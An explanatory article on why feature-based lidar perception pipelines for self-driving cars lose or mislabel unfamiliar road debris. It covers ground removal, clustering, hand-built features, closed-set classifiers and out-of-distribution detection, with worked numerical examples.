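# Why feature-based scene analysis misses unfamiliar objects, and the problem of out-of-distribution detection

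## What is feature-based scene analysis, and when is an object outside the training distribution?

Feature-based scene analysis is a method for turning raw sensor data into a list of named objects. A program divides the data into segments, each a group of pixels or 3D points that it treats as one object or surface. For each segment, it computes numbers called features, such as height, volume or average brightness. A classifier trained on labelled examples then uses these features to assign the segment a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". People fix the list of classes beforehand, so no class is correct for an object of a kind missing from the list.

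The term "scene analysis" appears in the title of Richard Duda and Peter Hart's textbook *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973), written when artificial intelligence researchers were extending image analysis to the three-dimensional surroundings of robots. The later edition, *Pattern Classification* (Duda, Hart and Stork, 2001), illustrates feature-based classification with fish. A camera photographs each fish, a program measures features such as length, and a classifier outputs either "salmon" or "sea bass". If length is the only feature, the classifier gives one name to everything shorter than a threshold and the other to everything longer. A boot also has a length, so the classifier would label a boot in front of the camera as one of the two fish. A classifier like this one, which must assign every input to one of its known classes, is called a closed-set classifier.

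### One lidar scan, from points to plan

A camera records a dense grid of pixels, each with values for colour or brightness but not distance. A lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser light and detecting the reflection. Many research vehicles carry a spinning lidar with a stack of lasers, or beams, each of which measures one row of points as the unit turns. Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the returning light. The gaps between points widen with distance, so the same object yields far fewer points at 50 metres than at 10.

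Himmelsbach, Müller and colleagues, in *LIDAR-based 3D Object Perception*, describe a complete pipeline that they demonstrated in 2008 on a Volkswagen Touareg. The car's 64-beam lidar rotated ten times a second, producing a scan of about 100,000 points each time. Suppose one of these scans includes a sofa lying in the lane ahead.

The program first corrects the points for the vehicle's own movement during the revolution. It then lays a grid of 100 by 100 metres over the scene, with cells 15 centimetres wide, and computes the height difference between the highest and lowest points in each cell. Cells with a difference under 15 centimetres count as free ground, a limit the team derived from the size of the vehicle's tyres. The program joins neighbouring cells above the limit into segments, fits a box around each segment and collects all the points inside. This step doesn't assume any particular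 shape, so the sofa should become a segment as readily as a car would.

The program then thins the segment to 200 points and reduces these to a feature vector of 28 numbers. Four describe the segment as a whole: the maximum, mean and variance of intensity, and the volume of the box. The other 24 summarise local shape. For each point, the program takes up to 20 neighbours within half a metre and computes the three eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which measure how far the neighbours spread along three perpendicular directions. It scales the eigenvalues to sum to one, orders them so that d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ d₃, and derives three measures: d₁ for scatter, d₁ − d₂ for resemblance to a line, and d₂ − d₃ for resemblance to a surface. Three more measures give the fraction of the points in a thin vertical cylinder that lies in each third of its height. A four-bin histogram of each of the six measures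 gives the 24 numbers. For the sofa, the 28 numbers describe a bulky object with some flat surfaces and a certain reflectivity.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes to leave the widest possible margin on either side. The team trained it on 284 hand-labelled segments, 109 vehicles and 175 non-vehicles, and it reached about 97% accuracy in cross-validation, a test on examples held back from training. Depending on which side of the boundary the sofa's vector falls, the classifier labels it "vehicle" or "non-vehicle". "Non-vehicle" would be correct, but the boundary's position depends on which non-vehicles the team happened to collect.

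The label matters because later stages act on it. The Touareg's task was to follow a lead vehicle, and its tracker considered only segments labelled "vehicle". Ten times a second, the tracker matched one of these segments to the leader and updated its estimate of the leader's position and speed with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of motion with each new measurement. The planner steered along the leader's path and used a separate routine to avoid nearby obstacles. The car followed its leader this way for up to 60 kilometres.

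Other groups built similar pipelines. In *Motion Segmentation and Scene Classification from 3D LIDAR Data*, Steinhauser, Ruepp and Burschka described theirs, which passes clusters of points to mission planning, as a step towards "cognitive scene analysis" for outdoor vehicles. *All Weather Perception* (2016) lists segmentation, data association, tracking and classification as the usual components of a self-driving vehicle's perception. Classification was rarer a decade earlier. At the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless cars, the rules ensured that any object within the road boundaries was another vehicle, so teams did not have to deal with unfamiliar objects there. This is probably why, according to Himmelsbach and colleagues, most teams did little or no classification.

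### The training distribution and departures from it

Statistical learning theory treats training examples as random draws from a probability distribution P(X, Y), called the training distribution, where X is the input (here a segment's measurements) and Y is its label. This distribution can't be observed directly, only through the finite sample in the training set. The usual accuracy guarantees assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution. This is the closed-world assumption, and a departure from it is called a distribution shift. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two forms. In semantic shift, new classes appear, so the labels change and the inputs change with them. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes.

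A sofa on the road is a case of semantic shift if no sofas appeared in the training data. A car in heavy snow is a case of covariate shift for a system trained on dry roads. *All Weather Perception* points out that many well-known driving projects did their testing in the fair weather of California and Nevada, so this shift is a practical concern. A pedestrian at the far edge of the lidar's range, who returns six points, is hard to see but may involve no shift. The training data may contain plenty of distant pedestrians with six points each, along with distant signposts that look much the same.

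The three cases call for different responses. The classifier should still label a car in the snow as a car, without raising an alarm. The distant pedestrian will probably become clear within a few scans, but the sofa will not fit a known class however close the vehicle gets. Real scenes mix all three cases, and so do many tests. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of testing whether models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can flag pictures from Places, a collection of scenes. The two collections differ in both subject and the general character of their images, so it is unclear from a good result which difference the detector picked up. The paper proposes a benchmark that varies the two shifts separately.

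Researchers do not fully agree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Yang and colleagues regard new classes as the main target, but they allow that some classifiers, such as medical ones, might reasonably reject any image that departs from their training conditions. For road debris, it is more useful to define an out-of-distribution (OOD) object narrowly, as an object of a kind that the training data did not contain.

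This definition still leaves some cases unclear. Whether an object is a new kind depends on how people defined the classes. A camper van is new to a system with a class for saloon cars but arguably familiar to one with a class for vehicles. Some objects also appear in the training recordings without a label, so a model has received them as input but never learned a name for them. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), a lidar dataset of unusual objects on roads, leaves such objects, among them parking meters, utility boxes and lamps, out of its scoring because they would blur the line between familiar and unfamiliar.

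### Rejection, open-set recognition and anomaly segmentation

The oldest proposal for handling doubtful inputs is to let the classifier decline to answer, an idea that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule picks whichever option, answering or refusing, has the lower expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and λ for a refusal. If the most probable class has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier refuses when 1 − p > λ, or equivalently when p < 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, it answers only when it gives some class a probability of at least 0.9.

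The rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct and the list of classes is complete, but the list does not include sofas. The probabilities of the known classes still add up to one, so "car" can receive 0.97. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs in a region where the model cannot tell the classes apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike anything in the training set. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, makes the same distinction: "uncertain is not unknown". The six-point pedestrian is a candidate for ambiguity rejection, and the sofa for novelty rejection. A novelty rejector can work without the classifier's output because it only has to compare the input with the training data.

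Open-set recognition assumes that the list of training classes is incomplete. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues formally defined the task in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), after observing that almost all earlier recognition experiments had tested systems only on classes present in training. An open-set recogniser must accurately classify inputs from known classes and detect inputs from classes absent from training.

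In ordinary classification, OOD detection, a name in use since 2017, is nearly the same task as open-set recognition. In practice, the two differ in how methods are tested and what training data is permitted. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. OOD researchers usually treat one whole dataset as familiar and a different one as unfamiliar, so the images can also differ in style. They are also more willing to train with sample outliers, which open-set researchers discourage, as Yang and colleagues explain. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) likewise names the benchmark setup as the main difference between the two fields.

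Anomaly segmentation identifies which pixels or lidar points belong to something anomalous, rather than classifying the input as a whole. A single scan may contain tens of thousands of ordinary points and only thirty from a bucket. Nekrasov and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that is absent from the training data and could endanger the vehicle and its passengers, especially one on the driving surface. They distinguish this task from 3D open-set segmentation, where methods often rely on unknown objects being present, without labels, in the training scans. Such methods may do worse on objects that never appeared in those scans.

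### Why a longer list of classes does not suffice

Adding classes would solve this problem only if the list covered whatever turns up on roads, and crash records give some idea of how long that list would have to be. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year. The foundation, a road-safety charity, read a sample of 901 crash reports from Michigan and applied the proportions it found to national databases. The figures cover traffic in general, so they measure how common the hazard is, not how often automated vehicles fail to handle it.

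The 426 reports that mentioned the debris partly support the case for a longer list of classes. Tyres alone appear 68 times, and vehicle parts of all sorts account for 28.8% of the crashes after weighting, so a class for loose tyres would be worth having. Counts drop quickly below tyres, to seven mattresses or box springs, six sofas, six chairs and five kayaks. Rarer objects include a barbecue grill, a child's playhouse, a chicken coop and a cattle trough. An earlier study, *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016), used a different method and confirmed debris in 92 crashes. Its case list includes a swing set, a refrigerator and a steel beam.

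In the newer study, the type of debris was unknown in 20.6% of the crashes and recorded only in general terms, such as "large object" or "metal debris", in another 8.5%. So for more than a quarter of the crashes, the record doesn't identify the object specifically enough to add it to a list of object types.

Dataset builders have often responded with a catch-all class. Nekrasov and colleagues describe how builders group varied items under a label like "other object", then exclude that class from their benchmarks because the items differ so much. *Learning and the Unknown* rejects the catch-all class as a general solution. Such a class can cover the kinds of clutter collected for it, but a cattle trough may not resemble any of them.

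Swerving to avoid every unidentified object would also be dangerous. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that crashes following an attempt to avoid an object made up about a tenth of debris-related crashes but nearly half of the deaths.

### Where an unfamiliar object can disappear

The pipeline can miss the sofa, or a smaller object, at four stages. The first is sensing. Most of the objects that Nekrasov and colleagues recorded returned fewer than 50 lidar points on average, even with a 128-beam sensor, and the team did not score detectors on objects with fewer than five. The second is segmentation, which can merge an object with the ground or a neighbouring object. A plank lying flat, for example, would not reach the Touareg's 15-centimetre limit. If an object is lost at either stage, a later classifier or novelty detector that works on segments cannot recover it, because it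 has no segment to examine.

If the object does become a segment, the features may discard whatever made it distinctive. The classifier can't distinguish two objects with the same 28 numbers, even if they looked different in the original scan. The last place the object can be missed is the decision. Even if the features set it apart, a closed-set classifier will give it a familiar label. A confidence check would catch the error only if the confidence were low, and when Nekrasov and colleagues ran current lidar models on their anomalies, the models tended to label them as familiar classes with high confidence.

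## How does segmentation lose or distort an object before it is classified?

Lidar pipelines that don't use machine learning usually segment a scan by first removing the ground points, then grouping the remaining points into objects. *GHySSeg* (2026), which presents a ground-segmentation method for a newer type of lidar, describes ground removal as the first stage of most such pipelines.

Grouping depends on ground removal because every object on a road touches the road. If the ground points stayed in, a program that joins neighbouring points could link a pedestrian to a parked car through the road points between them and return both as one segment. Removing the ground points also saves computing time, since *Patchwork++* (Lee, Lim and Myung, 2022) reports that they make up about half of an outdoor scan.

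Both steps use thresholds, each based on an assumption about objects. We can see the effects of these assumptions by imagining a road with a plank 12 centimetres high lying in the lane, a suitcase 30 centimetres from a pedestrian, and a trailer 50 metres ahead.

### Removing the ground

The simplest method is a height threshold. The sensor's height above the road is known, so the program can discard every point less than, say, 20 centimetres above the expected road surface. This assumes that every object is at least 20 centimetres high. The plank is 12 centimetres high, so the program discards all of its points.

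A height threshold also assumes a level car on a flat road. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss point out in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans* that the method fails when the vehicle pitches or rolls. The error grows with distance. If the car's nose lifts by one degree, the road 20 metres ahead appears about 35 centimetres too low, and an object there has to be taller than about 55 centimetres to clear the 20-centimetre threshold. If the nose dips by one degree, the bare road there appears to rise above the threshold and is mistaken for an obstacle.

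Plane fitting estimates the road surface from the scan. A common algorithm, RANSAC, repeatedly picks a few points at random, fits a plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. The program keeps the plane with the most points close to it and removes all points within a set distance of that plane. Tilt matters much less, because the fitted plane tilts with the data. But the method assumes that a single plane describes the ground and that objects stick out from it by more than the set distance. With a distance of 20 centimetres, the program still removes the plank, and on a bumpy or sloping road it leaves parts of the ground in the scan.

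Lee and colleagues' method, Patchwork++, fits many small planes instead. It first deletes phantom points below the road, which appear when laser light bounces off a car bonnet or a window. It then divides the scan into patches in rings around the sensor. In each patch, it sets aside points that form a vertical surface and fits a plane starting from the lowest remaining points. The plane counts as ground if it faces roughly upwards and is low and flat enough.

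The program adjusts its height and flatness limits as it runs. For each ring, it sets each limit to the mean value for the planes it has already accepted as ground, plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The limits therefore tighten on a motorway and loosen on a rough country road. A final step reclassifies a rejected patch as ground if its roughness is normal for the current scan.

This removes much of the hand-tuning, but it keeps the assumption that the lowest points in a patch are ground and that ground is smooth. A low, flat object can meet the same conditions.

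### Tests on low obstacles

Lee and colleagues tested Patchwork++ on SemanticKITTI, a collection of labelled street scans, and reported an F1 score of 96.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of points marked as ground that really are ground) and recall (the share of true ground points that the program finds). Losing a small object barely changes this score. In a scan of 100,000 points, half of them ground, marking all thirty points of a bucket as ground would lower precision by only about 0.06 percentage points. On the same dataset, *GroundGrid* (2024) found that Patchwork++ had high recall but lower precision than its competitors, which suggests that it marks too much of the scene as ground.

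Nekrasov and colleagues are more critical of ground removal, which they say is often sensitive to its settings and misses many smaller objects. They cite Patchwork++ as the example. This claim comes from their review of earlier work, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. But it matters for their dataset, where a typical anomaly is less than a metre high.

Newer methods do not always use tighter limits. *GSeg3D* (Lodhi and Hertzberg, 2025) presents a method designed for safety-critical uses that treats points within 12.5 centimetres of a locally fitted plane as ground. The top of the plank, 12 centimetres up, would fall within that limit. The paper evaluates the method on SemanticKITTI by counting correctly labelled points, with no separate score for low objects.

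Ming, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *LOGOS*, tested low objects separately. They used 1,270 scans from city streets and an active mine, chosen because they contain small obstacles such as kerbs, fallen rocks and potholes, with a label for every point. Their method fits small flat patches to the road, discards patches that don't continue smoothly from their neighbours, and blends the rest into a continuous surface. Any point far enough above or below this surface counts as an obstacle.

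At identifying points on small raised obstacles in the middle of the road, fitting a single plane had an F1 score of 0.20, Patchwork++ 0.36 and the new method 0.68. Patchwork++ still labelled 92.6% of all points correctly in this test, because most of the points were road. Potholes were harder, with a best F1 score of 0.35.

The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because Patchwork++ was built for dense, spinning 64-beam lidars, as *GeLiFiSH* (2026) notes, and the street scans came from a lidar with a different, non-repeating scan pattern. F1 also combines missed obstacles with false alarms, so these scores aren't miss rates. Even so, the best method's 0.68 is far below the 96% that ground segmentation scores on the standard benchmark.

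Lowering the threshold would help, but the lowest usable value depends on the roughness of the road as well as on the objects the vehicle needs to detect. Ming and colleagues used 5 centimetres on streets, which would be low enough to separate the plank from the ground. In the mine, the ground was so uneven that they had to raise the threshold to 15 centimetres, and the same plank would again be treated as ground.

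### Grouping points by distance

After ground removal, Euclidean clustering groups a point with every other point closer than a chosen radius, then repeats this from each newly added point until no more are within reach. The method relies on gaps within an object being smaller than the radius and gaps between objects being larger.

With a radius of 50 centimetres, the suitcase 30 centimetres from the pedestrian ends up in the same segment as the pedestrian. This is under-segmentation, in which one segment covers several objects. Halving the radius to 25 centimetres separates the two but can split objects further away. If neighbouring lidar beams are 0.4 degrees apart, the horizontal rows of points on the back of a trailer 50 metres ahead are about 35 centimetres apart. The smaller radius is too short to connect these rows, so each becomes a separate segment, which is called over-segmentation.

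No single radius segments both objects correctly, because separating the suitcase from the pedestrian requires a radius below 30 centimetres and keeping the trailer whole requires one above 35. The program could use a larger radius for more distant points, which would fix this scene if the pedestrian is close to the sensor. However, the program would still merge a pedestrian and a suitcase standing next to the trailer.

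Changing the radius also does not help with the plank, which is removed before clustering starts. Keeping the plank requires a lower ground threshold, but this can cause the pedestrian and the suitcase to be merged again. If the lower threshold leaves a bump of road halfway between them, the 30-centimetre gap becomes two gaps of 15 centimetres, and even the smaller radius joins the pair.

Many pipelines, including the Touareg's, save time by grouping occupied grid cells instead of individual points. The cell width then plays the role of the radius. With 15-centimetre cells, two objects 20 centimetres apart may have no empty cell between them, depending on where the grid lines fall. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss observe that grid methods tend to merge objects that are close together, and some also merge objects at different heights above the same spot.

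Tuncer and Schulz, in *A Framework for the Segmentation and Classification of 3D Point Clouds*, counted how often segmentation merges familiar objects with something else. They used KITTI, which was recorded from a car driving through Karlsruhe. Grid-based grouping merged 60 of the 293 pedestrians in their test set and 31 of the 141 cyclists, but only 15 of the 1,942 cars. Small objects near large ones were merged most often.

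The merging also affected the labels. In one scene, a person steps out of a car and the program puts both in one segment, which the classifier labels "car". Across the test set, it labelled 55 of the 293 pedestrians as cars or vans, and Tuncer and Schulz attribute most such errors to merging. Debris beside a parked car could be missed in the same way, and the label "car" would still be correct for most of the segment.

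### Grouping points by angle

Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss avoid a fixed radius by working with a range image, a grid of distance readings with one row for each lidar beam and one column for each horizontal direction. Their method, first published in *Fast Range Image-Based Segmentation of Sparse 3D Laser Scans for Online Operation*, compares each reading with its four immediate neighbours.

Take two neighbouring readings at distances d₁ and d₂, where d₁ is the longer, and let ψ be the angle between the two laser beams. Draw a line between the two measured points. The angle β between this line and the longer beam follows from

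tan β = d₂ sin ψ / (d₁ − d₂ cos ψ).

The angle β is close to 90 degrees when both points lie on a surface facing the sensor, because d₁ and d₂ are then nearly equal, and it is small when one point is far behind the other. The program joins the points if β is above a threshold θ, which Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss set at 10 degrees, and otherwise separates them. This assumes that an object's surface meets the beam at a reasonably steep angle, so that a sharp jump in distance marks the object's edge.

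The back of the trailer is no longer a problem, because β is close to 90 degrees between neighbouring rows however far apart they are. A suitcase beside the pedestrian is also segmented as a separate object, because some beams pass through the gap between them.

A partly hidden suitcase standing 30 centimetres behind the pedestrian is more difficult. Suppose neighbouring readings in a row are 0.2 degrees apart. When the pedestrian is 10 metres away, β is about 6.6 degrees and the program separates the two. At 20 metres, with the same gap between them, β is about 13 degrees and the program merges them.

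The trailer's long side causes the opposite error. If the trailer is in the next lane with its side 3 metres to the left of the sensor, beams that land more than about 17 metres away meet the side at less than 10 degrees, and the program splits that part of the side into vertical strips. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss acknowledge this weakness for flat surfaces nearly parallel to the beams, though they found it rare in practice. Lowering θ to 5 degrees would keep the side whole out to about 34 metres, but it would merge the suitcase with the pedestrian at 10 metres as well.

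In a test on 30 hand-labelled scans, they counted an object as found if a segment overlapped with at least 80% of it. At 10 degrees, their method did better than a grid-based one at every cell size they tried, and about as well as Euclidean clustering on dense 64-beam scans. Its main advantage over Euclidean clustering on those scans was speed, since it took 4 milliseconds per scan instead of 4 seconds. For sparser 16-beam scans, where a fixed radius struggles more, they showed examples of better segments but reported no scores.

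### Measuring merged and split objects

Held, Guillory and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a larger scale in *A Probabilistic Framework for Real-time 3D Segmentation* (2016). They also used KITTI, which contains more than 42,000 hand-drawn boxes around objects in almost 7,000 scans. They tuned their method on two of the 21 recordings and tested it on the other 19.

For each box, they took G, the set of non-ground points inside it, and found the segment S that shared the most points with G. They counted

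- an under-segmentation error if |S ∩ G| / |S| < 0.5, meaning that less than half of the segment belonged to the object;
- an over-segmentation error if |S ∩ G| / |G| < 1, meaning that the segment missed even one of the object's points.

A fast method that used only point positions made errors on 19.4% of objects within 15 metres of the car. Euclidean clustering did worse, with error rates between 23% and 40% for radii of 10 centimetres, 20 centimetres and 1 metre. These results are about ten years old but still useful, because they separate segmentation errors from classification errors.

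The measure misses two kinds of error that matter for unfamiliar objects. First, it uses only non-ground points, so it doesn't count an object that ground removal has erased. Second, it covers only objects with a box. Suppose the program merges the pedestrian, which returns 200 points, with the suitcase, which returns 40. The pedestrian makes up 83% of the segment, well above the limit, so it doesn't count as an under-segmentation error. The suitcase makes up only 17% and would count as one, but only if someone had drawn a box around it. The true rate for small, unfamiliar objects could therefore be considerably higher than 19.4%.

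To reduce the errors, Held and colleagues computed the probability that a group of points was a single object. Their program split a segment if it was more likely to contain several objects, and merged two segments if together they were more likely to be one. It used three kinds of evidence:

- **Spatial:** the size d of the gap between two groups of points. They modelled gaps within one object by the density (1/μ_S) e^(−d/μ_S), and gaps between different objects by the same formula with a larger mean, μ_D. A wide gap therefore favours two objects, without a sharp cut-off.
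- **Temporal:** how the points had been grouped in earlier scans. If a pedestrian walked up to a wall, the program could use the earlier scans, in which the two were apart, to separate them.
- **Semantic:** what a classifier made of the segment. A gap of 15 centimetres is plausible within a car, while for a person 3 centimetres is more reasonable. Each known class also had a typical length and width, so a "pedestrian" as wide as two people was probably two objects.

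Adding temporal evidence alone lowered the error rate within 15 metres from 19.4% to 16.4%, and semantic evidence alone lowered it to 15.4%. Adding both lowered it to 10.2%, a larger drop than the two separate drops combined. Better segments also made the tracker confuse one object with another 25% less often.

The semantic evidence helps least with an object of no known class. The classifier had three named classes, pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and put everything else into a background class that the team treated as "unknown". An unknown object has no typical size and no typical gap between its parts, so the program falls back on spatial and temporal evidence. This is sensible because the program can still produce a segment for a cattle trough, but it can't determine whether two pieces 20 centimetres apart are one trough or two.

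The results fit this explanation. Over all distances, the full method reduced errors by 48.4% for objects that were classified correctly, but by only 5.8% for those classified incorrectly. The second figure comes from labelled objects that the classifier got wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar objects. Poor segmentation may also have caused some of the misclassifications, because a badly segmented object is harder to classify. The reduction could be even smaller for an unfamiliar object if the classifier gave it a familiar label, because the program would then apply the wrong size and spacing to it.

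Semantic evidence can sometimes indirectly help separate an unfamiliar object from its neighbour. If the classifier labels the pedestrian and suitcase together as "pedestrian", the segment may be too wide for one person, and the program may split it. The suitcase would then have its own segment even though no class fits it. This only works when the neighbour is familiar and the extra object noticeably changes the segment's size. A suitcase beside a car, for example, adds little to the car's dimensions.

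Temporal evidence is weak for debris too, because debris usually lies still. Tuncer and Schulz also used movement to split segments that were the wrong size for their label, which reduced the number of merged pedestrians from 60 to 13. They report that their method could not reliably separate objects that were standing still, or pedestrians walking together in the same direction. If a box fell off a lorry before the vehicle arrived and now lies against the kerb, such a method has no movement it can use to separate the box from the kerb.

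### Why later stages cannot recover a missing segment

A merged object is still partly recoverable because its points remain in the segment, and later evidence may lead the program to split it. When an object is lost to ground removal, no segment contains its points. If a scan with the plank and a scan of the same road without it yield the same segments after ground removal, any later stage that uses only segments must give the same output for both.

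Driving closer doesn't help either, because the additional laser points that land on the plank are still at most 12 centimetres above the road. On a level road, the 20-centimetre threshold discards them in every scan until the wheels reach the plank. Only a component that works from the original points could detect it, such as a separate obstacle check or a neural network that predicts object masks without a ground-removal step.

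## Why do hand-built features give an unseen object a familiar label?

Once an object has its own segment, the classifier uses only that segment's features, so it can label a roll of carpet standing on end as a pedestrian if the features match. Which objects it confuses depends on what information the features discard.

### What common features discard

The height and width of a segment separate cars from pedestrians well, but they describe only the size of the box around the object, so a rolled carpet can have the same height and width as a slim adult.

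Eigenvalue measures, which the Touareg team used in a slightly different form, describe local shape. Thomas, Deschaud and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Classification of 3D Point Clouds with Multiscale Spherical Neighborhoods*, compute them from all the points within a chosen radius of a given point. If these n points are p₁, …, pₙ and their mean is p̄, the covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(pᵢ − p̄)ᵀ.

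From its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃, which measure the spread in three directions, the program computes

- linearity = (λ₁ − λ₂) / λ₁
- planarity = (λ₂ − λ₃) / λ₁
- sphericity = λ₃ / λ₁

Linearity is near 1 for an overhead wire, planarity is near 1 for a wall, and sphericity is near 1 for a dense bush, whose points spread about equally in all directions. The three measures always add up to 1, and *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Shape-Aware Neighborhood Weights and Neighborhood Sizes* (2020) interprets them as the probabilities that a point belongs to a line, a surface or a solid part of the scene.

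These measures discard much of the information in the points. Two hundred points have 600 coordinates, but their covariance matrix has only six distinct entries. Taking the eigenvalues removes the orientation and leaves three numbers. Dividing by λ₁ removes the size and leaves two independent ones. A wall and a flat road therefore have the same planarity. A hoop and a solid disc also do, if the neighbourhood is large enough to include the whole object.

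Thomas and colleagues restored some of this information with further features, such as the sum of the eigenvalues for size and the angle to the vertical for orientation. They computed 18 features at each of eight radii, from 10 centimetres to 12.8 metres, or 144 per point. They also added colour where it was available, because closed doors and windows are "indistinguishable in 3D".

The features worked well on familiar classes. In a scan of a 160-metre Paris street, the team measured the overlap between predicted and true points as a share of all points in either set, and got 98% for facades, 95% for cars and 78% for pedestrians. But we can learn little about unfamiliar objects from these scores. A separate indoor test used a dataset with a "clutter" class for everything outside its twelve named categories, and the team left clutter out of both training and testing. The classifier would have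 to give any point on a piece of clutter one of the twelve names, and the mistake wouldn't affect the score.

Hand-built features of this kind are still used. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) uses linearity, planarity and sphericity, among others, to classify lidar points.

A spin image keeps more of the shape. The program picks a point on the object and draws a line through it at right angles to the surface. For each nearby point, it records the distance from this line and the position along it, then collects these pairs in a two-dimensional histogram. The histogram stays the same if the object turns around the line, so a car's heading needn't affect its label. However, it also discards each point's direction around the line. If the program centres a spin image on the seat of a round stool, moving all the legs around the line to one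 side leaves the histogram unchanged.

A common hand-built feature for camera images is the histogram of oriented gradients. The program divides the picture into small cells and, in each cell, adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions. This preserves outlines but discards most of the colour, the overall brightness and the exact position of an edge within its cell. A life-size cardboard cut-out of a person therefore has nearly the same histograms as the person.

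Designers discard information such as colour and heading because a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in a red coat or facing the other way, and features that ignore these differences let the classifier learn from fewer examples. But designers can judge what is irrelevant only for the classes they know, so they may discard the property that distinguishes an unfamiliar object.

### The "background" class in a Stanford system

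*Towards 3D Object Recognition via Classification of Arbitrary Object Tracks* (Teichman, Levinson and Thrun, 2011) describes a system that classifies tracked objects as cars, pedestrians, bicyclists or background. Stanford's research car, Junior, used it with a 64-beam lidar.

*Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes how the method worked on the car. The program removes the ground, groups the remaining points into segments, and follows each segment from scan to scan. One classifier scores the object's shape in every scan. Its features include virtual camera images of the object, made after the program turns it to a standard orientation. A second classifier scores features of the object's motion over the whole track. Both use boosting, which combines many simple rules into a weighted vote. A Bayes filter then combines the scores into one label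 for the track.

Teichman and colleagues evaluated the system on about 14,000 labelled tracks, containing 1.3 million point clouds, from about an hour of recording on and around busy streets. It labelled 98.5% of tracks correctly, counting only objects that the earlier stages had segmented and tracked properly. Levinson and colleagues say the system's main limitation is failures at those earlier stages, such as merging a pedestrian with the pole of a crossing button.

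The 98.5% is also weak evidence of how the classifier handles kinds of object that never appeared in the recordings. It can put such an object in the background class, but that catch-all class depends on the examples collected for it. The background label also doesn't mark the object as new, since a hedge would get the same label.

Whether this matters depends on what the system does with background objects. In their follow-up paper, *Tracking-based semi-supervised learning* (2011), Teichman and Thrun show tracked objects that fit none of the three named classes as grey outlines. A mattress shown this way has no useful name, but the system still tracks its position. In *What Could Move?*, Wang, Posner and Newman instead propose first separating possible cars, pedestrians and bicyclists from the background, then classifying only those. If the program treated the mattress as background at the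 first step, it would not pass the mattress to any later classifier.

The background class does not help if the new object resembles a pedestrian, and repeated scans can make the error worse. A basic Bayes filter multiplies the odds from successive scans as if each were independent evidence. If the shape of a standing carpet favours "pedestrian" over "background" by three to one in each scan, the odds after ten scans (one second) are about 59,000 to one, even though the carpet has produced the same features each time. The motion classifier might correct this because the carpet never moves, but a person waiting at the kerb may not move either.

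### Two objects, two kinds of failure

A made-up classifier with only two features, height and width in metres, makes it possible to calculate what happens. It has three classes, with these means:

- pedestrian: (1.7, 0.6)
- car: (1.5, 1.8)
- pole: (3.0, 0.2)

Each class follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres on both axes, and all three are equally common. If dₖ is an object's distance from the mean of class k in standard deviations, the probability of that class is

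P(k) = exp(−dₖ²/2) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2).

Now suppose two unfamiliar objects appear on the road. One is a roll of carpet standing on end, 1.6 metres high and 0.6 metres wide. The other is a mattress lying flat, 0.25 metres high and 1.9 metres wide. Their distances from the class means, in standard deviations, are:

| Object | Pedestrian | Car | Pole | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.3 | Pedestrian |
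| Mattress | 9.7 | 6.3 | 16.2 | Car |

The classifier labels the carpet "pedestrian" with a probability above 99.9999%. The carpet's features are typical of pedestrians, since about 88% of real pedestrians are further from the pedestrian mean than the carpet.

The mattress is unlike anything in the training data. Only about three real cars in a billion would be as far from the car mean. Yet the classifier labels it "car" and calculates a probability of error of about one in a trillion. The formula compares the classes only with one another, so a class that matches poorly can still get a high probability if the others match worse. The mattress is 6.3 standard deviations from "car" and 9.7 from "pedestrian", and the formula makes this difference enormous by squaring the distances and then taking exponentials.

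The classifier's confidence can increase when an object is even further from the training data. A ladder lying across the road, 0.25 metres high and 5 metres wide, is 17 standard deviations from the car mean, but the odds in favour of "car" rise to about 10⁵² to one. A rule that rejects labels below 90% confidence would accept all three labels.

A distance test measures how far an object's features are from the nearest class mean and flags the object if the distance exceeds a threshold. The Mahalanobis detector extends this idea to features with unequal or correlated spreads. With a threshold of about 3 standard deviations, the test flags 1% of familiar objects, and it also flags the mattress, which is 6.3 standard deviations from the nearest mean. To flag the carpet, the test would need a threshold below 0.5, and it would then also flag about 88% of familiar objects.

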